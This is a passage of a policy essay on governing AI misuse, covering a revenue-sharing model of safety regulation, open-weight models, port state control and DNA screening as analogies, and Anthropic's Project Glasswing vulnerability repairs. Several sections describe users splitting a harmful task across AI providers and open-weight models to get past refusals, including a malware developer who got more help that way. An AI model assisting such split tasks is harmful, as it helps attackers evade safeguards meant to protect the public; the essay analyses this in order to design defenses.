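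In the simplest version of their model, the developer first brings the product to a safety level β₀, at a cost of c₀β₀². The adapter then raises it to β₁, at a cost of c₁(β₁ − β₀)². Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is rβ₁. The developer receives a share δ of the revenue and the adapter receives the rest. Profits are therefore

developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

adapter: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)².

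Let both costs and r equal 1, and let the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 and the final safety level is 0.5. Now suppose the regulator requires the adapter to deliver at least 0.4, which is below the current level. The developer knows that the adapter must reach 0.4 even without help. If the developer contributes nothing, it has no costs and receives half of the 0.4 revenue, for a profit of 0.2. That is more than the 0.1875 it earned before, so it stops investing in safety. The adapter does only the minimum, so the rule lowers the final safety level from 0.5 to 0.4.

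| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Adapter adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4, for the adapter only | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the adapter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With these values, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 for the adapter alone reduces safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that such a range exists whenever the two companies share the revenue. Only a weak rule has this effect, since a minimum above the unregulated level can't lower safety. Their proof applies only to rules for the adapter. In their numerical example, regulating the developer alone improved safety slightly.

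In the last row, both companies earn more under regulation than without it. Each would benefit if both invested more, but neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so. A rule that binds both solves this problem, which may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

The result depends on several assumptions. The developer moves first and knows how the adapter will respond. Safety is a single number that a regulator can measure. The companies always comply or withdraw, and if either withdraws, both earn nothing. Costs rise with the square of the effort, although the researchers expect similar results for higher powers. The basic proof covers one developer and one adapter, without competitors.

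The model's most doubtful assumption when applied to misuse is that customers pay more for safety. They may pay for a medical chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, but probably not for a monitor that stops someone else's fraud. If safety brought in no revenue, neither company in the model would invest in it without a rule, so a weak rule could not reduce their investment. The companies in the model also work on the same product in turn, whereas a user who splits a task combines separate products. The model is more relevant to resellers, such as the life-science platform that Anthropic banned. If a law required only resellers to monitor their users, and set a low standard, developers might reduce their own monitoring, which is a reason to regulate both.

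### Do open-weight models escape any floor?

The strongest practical objection to a common minimum standard for AI is that users can avoid it by running an open-weight model. A law can require the developer to test the model and train it to refuse certain requests before release. The EU does this for open-weight models with systemic risk. But such a law is hard to enforce on copies that people have already downloaded, and developers in countries without one may not add safeguards.

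How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best hosted ones. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that they were about three months behind on average, using an index that combines many benchmarks. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and remain some months behind the best hosted models. The main Chinese developers' home regulators do not take part in the Paris Call.

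A minimum standard for hosted models mainly delays access to dangerous abilities. If hosted models acquire a dangerous ability in January and open-weight models acquire it in June, safeguards on hosted models can restrict that ability for five months, which defenders can use to repair software flaws, for example. After that, someone who needs only that ability can get it from an open-weight model that no one monitors. The standard remains useful as long as hosted models are ahead, because it still restricts their newer abilities.

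The average lag of open-weight models on benchmarks is only a rough guide to how long a common minimum standard would delay a particular harm. These models might trail by much more in a specialized field, or not at all on an easy task such as writing fraudulent messages. The largest of them also need expensive hardware, so many people use them through hosting companies, which a minimum standard can cover.

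Splitting weakens this protection further. The open-weight model has to do only the parts that hosted models refuse, so a dangerous task may become feasible before any open-weight model can do it alone. This is a good reason to test hosted models together with the best open-weight models, and to repeat the tests when a better open-weight model appears.

When a country taxes too little, the minimum tax lets another country collect the difference. But no second authority can add a missing monitor to a private copy of an open-weight model. The objection is therefore right about some tasks, and will apply to more of them as open-weight models improve. It does not show that a common minimum standard is useless, just as the exemption for American groups does not make the minimum tax useless.

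### What would a linking rule between AI providers need to know?

Under a linking rule, a provider's response to a request would depend on how another provider had treated a related one. For instance, if one provider refused part of a task, a second might refuse the remaining parts. Such a rule could in principle help where a common minimum standard can't, because it does not require providers to have the same policy.

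To apply such a rule to an individual user, the second provider would need to know at least:

- that the same person was using both services;
- what the person had asked the first provider, and whether it had answered;
- that the requests belonged to one task;
- which provider should act first, so that harmless users don't face unnecessary refusals from both.

Tax offices have much more information for matching transactions than AI providers have for matching requests. A hybrid payment appears in the accounts of two named companies, and a tax office can require the company claiming a deduction to prove that it qualifies. Two requests to different AI providers may not share a name, an amount or any wording. If providers shared enough information to match them, they would expose many innocent people's conversations. A user could also avoid a matching rule by sending one part of the task to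 an open-weight model, because its use isn't reported to anyone.

A linking rule for models would need much less information. A provider could test other available models to learn what they can do and what they refuse, without needing any customer's data or knowing what a particular person did elsewhere. Suppose a harmful task has seven parts and the best open-weight model can do five of them. The provider would then gain most by guarding the other two, because a user could get help with the first five anyway. It would still have reasons to refuse openly malicious requests for any part, but it could be less strict with ordinary questions about the first five.

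This rule shares the main advantage of the OECD's, because a provider can adopt it without persuading lenient providers to change. But the two guarded parts may have many legitimate uses, so honest users would bear the consequences of another developer's leniency. The provider would also have to repeat its tests whenever a new model appeared, and keep the results private, because a list of what each model refuses would help people choose where to send each part. If a new open-weight model could do all seven parts, the provider would have nothing left to guard.

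Governments could require such tests without requiring every provider to refuse the same things. The EU could specify that evaluations under the AI Act must consider the strongest open-weight models available. That would give the Code's reference to realistic attackers a definite meaning and link the safeguards on one model to the abilities of the others.

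## Controls where the harm is done

Stricter rules for hosted models do little about the part of a task that a user completes on a private copy of an open-weight model. Another remedy is to check the activity at a point it has to pass through, whichever regime it came from, as governments have long done with foreign ships.

### Lenient flags and strict ports

A merchant ship has the nationality of the country that registers it, and that country is responsible for making sure the ship meets international rules on safety, pollution and working conditions. Owners can register their ships abroad, because Panama, Liberia and several other countries run open registers, which accept foreign-owned ships. Critics call such a register a flag of convenience, particularly when it uses low taxes and light enforcement to attract owners. Some open registers enforce the rules well, but an owner who wants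 a lenient one can find it. In Riles's terms this is jurisdictional arbitrage, since the ship and its cargo stay the same.

A European government cannot make a foreign register inspect its ships properly. But ships have to dock to unload, and the government has authority over any ship in its own ports. Shipping Telegraph's *Ship detention rate for 2024 rises on European port state control body* describes port state control as a check that visiting foreign ships comply with the international rules. Inspectors apply the treaties that their own country has ratified, even to ships from countries that have not ratified them. They can detain a ship with serious defects until the owner repairs it.

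An owner could still avoid a strict port by using a laxer one nearby. In 1978 the Liberian-registered tanker Amoco Cadiz ran aground off Brittany and spilled its oil. Four years later, fourteen European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU). Members follow common procedures and record their inspections in a shared database, so an inspector in one port can read what an inspector in another found. A ship keeps the same identification number for life, so its record survives a change of name, owner or flag. AI providers have no comparable shared database or permanent identifier for their users.

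The members cannot inspect every ship on every visit, so they give each one a risk profile. The profile depends on the ship's type, age and past defects, and on the records of its flag, its operating company and the organization that certified it. High-risk ships are due for inspection about every six months, and low-risk ships every two or three years. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) sorts flags into white, grey and black lists, from best to worst. The latest lists have counted toward ships' risk profiles since July 1, 2026, according to IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern in Paris MoU*. This is a kind of linking rule. A ship's treatment in port depends partly on how well its flag has enforced the rules, so an owner who picks a badly run register can expect more inspections.

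Paris MoU members carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025, which led to 688 detentions and 19 bans from the region's ports, according to Human Rights at Sea's *Paris MoU report highlights Maritime Labour Convention non compliance*. There were 15 bans the year before. Paris MoU (2026) reports that 4.18% of inspections ended in detention in 2025, up from 4.03% in 2024 but below the 4.25% of 2022. Fire safety was the most common area of non-compliance.

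These figures cannot show whether the system works. A rising detention rate could mean that ships are getting worse, or that inspectors are stricter or better at choosing which ships to inspect. The Tokyo MOU, a similar organization in the Asia-Pacific region, made a record 35,546 inspections in 2025 while its detention rate fell, according to its *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*. *Tokyo MOU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* reports that the organization considers its work effective because casualties at sea have also fallen, and that it finds a strong correlation between the detention and casualty rates. But both rates would also fall if owners were replacing old ships with better ones.

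A study by Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008) gives more direct evidence. Using data from Swedish inspections between 1996 and 2001, they found that ships had about 63% fewer deficiencies at their second inspection than at their first. Owners evidently repair at least some of what inspectors find. The study did not measure whether these repairs prevented accidents.

Port inspections have two weaknesses that matter for the comparison with AI. First, they miss ships that stay away from the region's ports. Crew Mirror's *Paris MoU Targets Fraudulent Certificates in Maritime Sector* reports that the Paris MoU's committee acknowledged this limitation in May 2026. Second, a growing number of ships sail with fraudulent registrations and certificates. Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) reports that the committee is preparing guidance on handling them. An inspector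 who doubts a certificate can still examine the ship.

### Why a model may be the wrong place to look

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue similarly in *AI safety is not a model property* that defenses against AI misuse should mainly be outside the model, where attackers use its output. Whether an output is harmful usually depends on what someone does with it, and the model often lacks that information. A developer who relies on defenses inside the model will therefore block many harmless requests and still miss harmful ones.

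Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks the recipient into opening a malicious link or file. The message might ask the recipient to open an attachment for a project due today. Honest colleagues send such messages all the time. The malicious part is the attachment or the linked page, which the model that wrote the message may never see. A model would have to refuse to write any emails to be certain of never writing a phishing email. But an email scanner can inspect the attachment and check the link against a list of known malicious sites.

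The example works well for a user who asks only for the email, but less well for one who also asks the same model to build a fake login page and collect the passwords, because that model has most of the context it needs. This situation is more common than it was in 2024 because AI agents now carry out long tasks from start to finish. The Iranian malware developer got more help from Claude after dividing the work, which suggests that context makes a difference. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest for split tasks, where the user deliberately keeps the context from each model.

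Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train models to refuse requests for them. Another exception is copyrighted text that a model has memorized. The essay originally also listed sexual images made without a person's consent, but a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person consented. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed and withdrew the exception in a note. They added that a developer may still reasonably refuse to make any nude images, because this inconveniences honest users much less than refusing to write emails would.

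This correction makes the rule more useful because the question becomes how much harm mistakes would do, rather than what a model can detect. A developer who cannot distinguish good requests from bad ones can still refuse all of them if the harm is severe and the honest uses are few. The same reasoning supports strict safeguards on a short list of biological questions.

The two authors repeated their main position in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They would still require anyone who hosts a model to monitor for misuse and report it, and they regard reviewing an account's history as much easier than judging single requests.

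In 2024 they cited an analysis that found little additional risk from open models that could automatically detect software flaws. That reassurance is weaker now, because by April 2026 Anthropic considered a model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. This also strengthens their case for outside defenses, since anyone who can download such a model can avoid every provider's monitor.

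### From the inbox to the bank

An email filter can check the sender's address, the destination of a link, the contents of a file and whether thousands of people received the same message. These checks don't depend on whether a person, one model or five models wrote the text. AI has made some old warning signs less useful, because a model can write fluently and send each victim a different message. But the criminal still needs the victim to open something, reveal something or pay.

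An email filter is less useful when the criminal writes from a real account. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes an attacker who took over a bank customer's email account and made fake phone calls to get the bank to transfer $1.5 million. The bank, which was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for security work, detected the fraud and stopped the payment. A message from the customer's address might well have passed a filter, but the money still had to go through the bank.

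This is a single success, and the company that reported it also supplied the model. It does illustrate the advantage of several checks in a row. If, to use invented rates, a filter stops 90% of fraudulent messages and a bank stops half of the payments that follow from the rest, only 5% of the attempts succeed, provided that the two checks fail independently. The criminal's choice of AI model would change these rates only if it made the message or the phone call more convincing.

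### Repairing software before an attack

Most computer break-ins depend on a software flaw, a stolen password or a person's mistake. Fixing a software flaw stops every attack that needs it, including attacks that use open-weight models or no AI.

In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The founding partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Within about a month, roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

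Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It expected their head start to be short because many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed only three months later, although with stronger protections.

In August, Anthropic began to widen access in a different way. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a company can have a newer model, Mythos 5, scan its code and suggest repairs, but its staff cannot give the model other instructions. A limit on a model's output is easier to enforce than a rule that depends on why someone is asking, and it gives a user who wants to split a task much less output to use.

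Finding flaws turned out to be easier than repairing them. Anthropic also scans open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes the results on a dashboard, which on November 2 showed:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models had found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms had reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that those firms had confirmed as real | 6,009 |
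| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore repaired about one in eight of the reported flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower figure of 217 and calls the result a "staggering failure". *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the figures differ because VulnCheck counts only the entries that Anthropic's public register marks as fixed, while Anthropic counts every repair that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to its report. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may help explain its tone, though Cornelißen confirms its individual figures.

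Neither number should be measured against all 37,966 candidates, because maintainers cannot repair a flaw that nobody has reported to them. Even so, progress is slow. By VulnCheck's count, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates between early September and early November but only 15 repairs. VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only 2 of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, which it takes as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. It could equally mean that maintainers repaired the flaws before attackers could use them, which was the purpose of the project.

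These figures also leave out most of what the partners did. As Cornelißen notes, outsiders cannot see the flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and quietly repair in their own products. Companies seem to repair their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning product Anthropic sells to businesses, customers used a publicly available Claude model to repair more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says open-source repairs are slower largely because they usually depend on volunteers.

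A patch protects only the people who install it, and it may help attackers find the flaw in copies that nobody has updated. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. This leaves less time between the announcement of a flaw and attacks that exploit it, so finding flaws faster helps defenders only if patches are also written and installed faster.

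### Suppliers of synthetic DNA

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that information is not the hard part of making biological weapons. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Experiments on misuse uplift suggest that models can add more knowledge than Narayanan and Kapoor assumed in 2024, but a physical project still needs suppliers. Companies that make DNA to order, which many legitimate laboratories use every day, are one important checkpoint.

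American guidance on screening these orders was voluntary when the government introduced it in 2010, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts. A 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal research funding. On November 5, 2026 the White House replaced it with a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main duties. Anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

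- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins;
- verify who the customer is;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology will set the standards and test the screening systems. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a laboratory. These machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. This requirement goes further than anything AI providers can do about open-weight models, because the check is built into the equipment. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

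A supplier apparently still sees only its own orders, since NTI describes no shared register of customers' orders across suppliers. But approved screening systems must report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, so the authorities could connect suspicious orders from different suppliers, much as FinCEN can connect reports from different banks. These reports would not include orders that nobody flags.

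The policy's main gap is that it covers only purchases made with federal money, so privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals may buy from a supplier that does no screening. Two bills in Congress would extend the screening requirement to the whole American market, and major American suppliers have endorsed legislation of this kind. Companies that screen carefully would benefit from a common minimum standard because they compete with others that avoid the expense. An open letter in June 2026, published in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), also called for mandatory screening.

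The European Commission proposed binding rules on synthetic DNA in December 2025, as part of a Biotech Act that needed approval from the European Parliament and member governments. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen orders if they wanted to sell to American customers. Port inspections work the same way, since a country can set conditions for entering its own market without changing another country's law.

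Until nearly all suppliers screen, buyers can look for one that doesn't, just as users can choose among AI models. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), it also calls for "strategic ambiguity", meaning that a bad actor should not be able to work out easily which suppliers might let an order through. AI providers have the same reason to keep quiet about what each model refuses. However, outsiders can't easily check a supplier whose weaknesses are confidential.

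### Harms without a common checkpoint

Ports are effective checkpoints because a cargo ship cannot unload just anywhere. Some harmful uses of AI have a similar bottleneck, and others have none:

| Harm | Possible checkpoint | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and payment fraud | Email services and banks | Payments outside the banking system |
| Break-ins through software flaws | The software itself | Repairs that nobody makes or installs |
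| Biological weapons | DNA suppliers and other sellers of materials | Sellers that do not screen |
| Political influence operations | Social media platforms | Many platforms, and content that may be true |
| Sexual images of real people | None before someone makes the image | Removal comes after the harm has begun |
| Surveillance by a government | None that is independent of the government | The government controls the place where the harm occurs |

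Influence operations are hard to stop, even for a platform that wants to. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy which found that true but misleading posts had far more effect than false ones. A platform can detect fake accounts, but it cannot remove every accurate news summary that someone might use to mislead. The phone surveillance system in Mali served the state, so no local authority was likely to inspect it. For such harms, refusals and account bans by AI providers may be the only outside control, even though the ban in that case came too late.

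### Who pays for the checkpoint?

When inspectors detain a ship, its owner pays for the repairs and loses money every day the ship stays in port. Under EU law, the owner also pays for the inspection. The owner, who chose a lenient flag and neglected the ship, therefore bears most of the cost. With AI, much of the cost of defenses outside the model falls on people who neither built the model nor misused it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that these defenses "impose a great cost on the rest of society". They think developers should pay some of it, but know of no legal tool that would make them do so.

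Repairing flaws already takes up volunteer maintainers' time, and in the spring some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they could not write fixes fast enough. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws. It had sent 3,225 of them directly to maintainers without an independent check, partly because some projects had asked for everything at once. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 19 of the 34 he analyzed were not security flaws and 6 were real but minor. Outside firms had confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, so the unreviewed reports may be much less reliable, though one project is a small sample.

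Anthropic has given $4 million to open-source security organizations, and in August it announced $35 million in credits for organizations that help secure open-source software. The credits pay for use of Anthropic's models, which can draft repairs, but a volunteer still has to decide whether each repair is correct. Paying people to review the reports before maintainers receive them would address the shortage more directly. A government could require AI developers to fund these reviews, though it would have to decide how to divide the cost among companies whose models can find the same flaws. Collecting a share from the developer of an open-weight model in another country would be even harder.
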